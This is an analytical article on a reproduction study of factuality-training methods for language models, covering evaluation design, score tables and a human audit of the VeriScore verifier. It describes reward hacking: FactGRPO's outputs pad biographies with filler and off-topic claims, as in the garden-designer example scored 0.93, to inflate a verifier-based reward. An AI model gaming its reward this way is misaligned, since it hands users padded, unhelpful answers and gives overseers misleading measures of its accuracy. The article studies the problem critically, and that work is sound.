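It is also unclear how much the factuality rewards contributed to any of these results. Amatya and colleagues tested four of the methods after supervised fine-tuning alone and found that the reward-based stage that followed changed accuracy on short questions by less than one point, and long-answer precision and F1 by less than three. Before reinforcement learning, FactGRPO already declined only 41.6% of SimpleQA questions and answered only 23.6% of TruthfulQA correctly, so its losses come from the supervised stage. FAITH's three-word biographies also come from that stage, because it trains on short reference answers.

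This weakens one of the study's main conclusions, that online and offline training perform about equally well. If neither kind of training changed the models, the experiment can't show which works better.

The common tests are also somewhat unfair to two of the methods. FLAME trains a model on its own answers, because training on unfamiliar facts encourages hallucination. The common tests reused answers from the older Llama-2-70B, so Llama-3.1 trained on another model's facts. FLAME's published gain was measured against standard alignment training, not against the starting model. In Lin and colleagues' results, the starting model scored 53.1 on biographies when its prompt included examples, higher than FLAME's 47.9. FLAME reduced the damage that standard training does, but the common tests don't measure this because they compare it with a model that has already been through such training.

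FAITH's problem definition covers only short answers. Amatya and colleagues argue that long answers are still a fair test because the FAITH paper presents the method as general. Long answers are a reasonable test of that claim, but a user who wanted biographies would have little reason to choose a method trained on trivia answers. FAITH's 25-point loss on TruthfulQA matters more, because TruthfulQA questions call for short answers.

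### The garden designer

The FactGRPO model's response to a request for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez began with a disclaimer that it might not have any information about him. The response then gave general statements that garden designers plan gardens and consider climate and soil, and that well-known ones include Gertrude Jekyll and Piet Oudolf. It ended with an apology for having no information about Suarez.

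In this answer, the model admitted that it didn't know him and then added filler. The factuality part of the reward gave the answer 0.93 out of 1, a score that needs at least 13 supported claims. The admission alone would have scored 0 because it contains no claims.

Other answers drifted off topic in similar ways. A request about a humorist called Shaolin produced facts about the Shaolin Temple (0.84), and one about Rangi Te Kanawa produced a short biography of the singer Kiri Te Kanawa (0.67). These examples all come from the run without the relevance term, but including it wouldn't have changed much, since it adds at most 0.1.

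VeriScore also counted repeated claims and fragments that made no claim. It credited one biography twice for saying that its subject was a community leader, once as "a community leader" and once as "an community leader". In another, it extracted bare song titles and marked them as supported.

Amatya and colleagues show that FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of filler claims in a biography, which they describe as reward hacking. But their data don't show that training taught the model to produce filler. Among the methods that give long answers, between 36% and 46% of biographies contained filler, and FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range. The relevance filter removed an average of 1.4 supported claims from each of the untrained model's biographies and 1.1 from each of FactGRPO's. On Alpaca-Fact, filler made up 25% of FactGRPO's supported claims and 20% of the untrained model's, which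 is a slight sign of learning. A larger effect would have been surprising after so little training.

Amatya and colleagues also scored each method's answers with every method's reward. The first row of the table gives the untrained model's reward, and the other rows show how far each method's answers score above or below it. Each column has its own scale, so scores can only be compared within a column.

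| Answers from | FLAME's reward | FactAlign's reward | KnowRL's reward | FactGRPO's reward | FAITH's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.13 | −1.15 | −0.392 | −1.000 | 3.85 |
| FLAME | −0.09 | −0.25 | +0.050 | 0.000 | +2.16 |
| FactAlign | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.026 | 0.000 | +0.03 |
| KnowRL | −0.12 | +0.03 | +0.004 | 0.000 | −0.32 |
| FactGRPO | −0.40 | −2.24 | −0.349 | +1.028 | −3.97 |

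(FAITH's own answers are missing because three of the rewards, including its own, are calculated per thousand words, which makes no sense for one-word answers.)

If training had worked as intended, each method's answers would score higher than every other model's on that method's own reward. Only FactAlign's and FactGRPO's do, and FactGRPO's lead is large because every other model's answers fail its reward's format check and get −1. On their own rewards, FLAME's answers score lower than the untrained model's, and KnowRL's score barely higher.

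Amatya and colleagues take the disagreement between columns as evidence that the rewards measure length, format or brevity instead of factuality. This is clearly true of FactGRPO's column, but the FLAME and KnowRL results also fit the simpler explanation that these short runs never optimised the reward very far.

### Differences between methods and differences between measurements

The scores depend on choices unrelated to training. Amatya and colleagues changed several of these choices and repeated their measurements.

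| Change | Effect on scores | Effect on the order of the methods |
|---|---|---|
| K raised from 5 to 29 | The untrained model's biography F1@K falls from 0.44 to 0.33 | None on biographies |
| Wikipedia article instead of web search | Biography precision falls by about 20 points | FLAME and FactGRPO move from below the untrained model to above it |
| Irrelevant claims removed | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact | FactGRPO drops from first to joint last on Alpaca-Fact, leaving FAITH aside |
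| Different judge for short answers | Up to a third of TruthfulQA labels change | FactGRPO and FAITH still do much worse than the rest |

Amatya and colleagues conclude that each of these choices moves the results more than any method does. That is true of the scores, but a change that lowers every model's score by the same amount leaves the differences between models unchanged. For example, changing K moves biography F1 by 0.11, but FactGRPO's first run leads the untrained model by 0.016 to 0.032 at all five values they tried. The choice of K therefore matters much more for comparing scores from two papers than for comparing two models within one paper.

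The evidence source is a more serious problem because changing it can reverse a comparison. FactGRPO's biographies were slightly less precise than the untrained model's when the verifier used web search, but significantly more precise when it used only the subject's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, so a method can look better or worse depending on which facts the source covers.

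Claim extraction adds noise of its own. When VeriScore processed the same answers twice, it returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. A single reworded claim makes two lists different, so this doesn't show how much the scores changed. FactAlign's rerun gives a better indication, because it used a version of SAFE to score one unchanged model twice on 64 questions and got results 1.5 points apart. FactAlign's gain of 2.7 points is larger than that, and it comes from scoring both models in the same session. But a gain of 1 or 2 points between scores from separate sessions could easily be noise.

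### Two people check 300 claims

Two of the study's authors independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models. They saw the prompt, the sentence the claim came from, and up to ten search results, but not VeriScore's verdict. They could mark a claim as supported, not supported or impossible to settle from the evidence, and the last two count as one category in the analysis. They also judged whether each claim was relevant to the prompt.

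The two agreed with each other on support for 78% of the claims they both labelled. Where they agreed, VeriScore's verdicts were very uneven:

| Automatic label | Share that both people confirmed |
|---|---|
| Supported | 97% |
| Unsupported | 65% |
| Relevant | 99% |
| Irrelevant | 55% |

VeriScore is therefore reliable when it accepts a claim, but it rejects too many claims that have support. In the untrained model's biographies, it marked 12.0 out of 27.6 claims as supported. If the sample's rates held for all of these claims, about 17 would have support, raising the supported share from 43% to 62%. This estimate is rough because the sample had equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and the rates leave out the claims on which the two people disagreed, which were probably harder.

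The relevance filter is also too strict. Nearly half of the claims it removed were relevant according to both people, so the 4 to 15 points by which it lowers precision are an upper bound.

The audit suggests that inflated scores come mostly from the metric crediting irrelevant or repeated claims, not from the verifier accepting false ones. For the untrained model, the relevance filter removed 12% of supported claims in biographies and 20% on Alpaca-Fact. If 55% of those removals were correct, between 6% and 11% of supported claims were irrelevant, whereas only about 3% of the claims the verifier accepted lacked support. Counting repeated claims as well would widen the difference.

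This inference holds for models that have had little training against the scorer, but it may not hold for others. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy for longer against a weak checker, most of the new credit came from checker errors. The people in this audit also judged claims against search results, so they would have accepted a false claim that many websites repeat. Fifty claims per model are too few to show whether any one method had trained its model to make false claims that the verifier accepts.

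Training may also discourage models from stating true but poorly documented facts, because a reward based on VeriScore treats a wrongly rejected claim the same as an invented one. The Wikipedia check gives this some support, since claims from FactGRPO and FLAME did better there than the untrained model's. But FactAlign trained against Wikipedia and didn't surpass the untrained model, and the reward-based stage changed little in any of these runs.

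### Limits of the rerun, and replies to it

Amatya and colleagues trained each method once per setup, except for extra runs of KnowRL and FactGRPO, so they can't say how much results vary between runs. All the common tests used adapters on one model with 8 billion parameters, so larger models or full fine-tuning could give different results. Training took about 770 GPU hours, 547 of them for FLAME at its original size, which left little for the other methods.

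Two of the four authors work at Factiverse, a fact-checking company that could benefit from doubts about whether training alone makes models reliable. But the paper is just as critical of automatic fact-checking, and the team has released its code, data and trained models.

The team contacted all five original groups about differences between their papers and their released materials. Only the FAITH group had replied by publication. They supplied the missing training data for the fifth step and confirmed that the settings file for Llama-3 was lost. The other four groups do not appear to have responded publicly by early December 2026.

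A fuller rerun would be most informative for FactGRPO, because its published gain was large and its reproduction was the least complete. Chen and colleagues have released their training code, data and the fast version of VeriScore. A team would need about nine times as many training steps as the reproduction used and far more hardware, since the original used 40 Nvidia H100 processors and the reproduction never used more than three processors at once.
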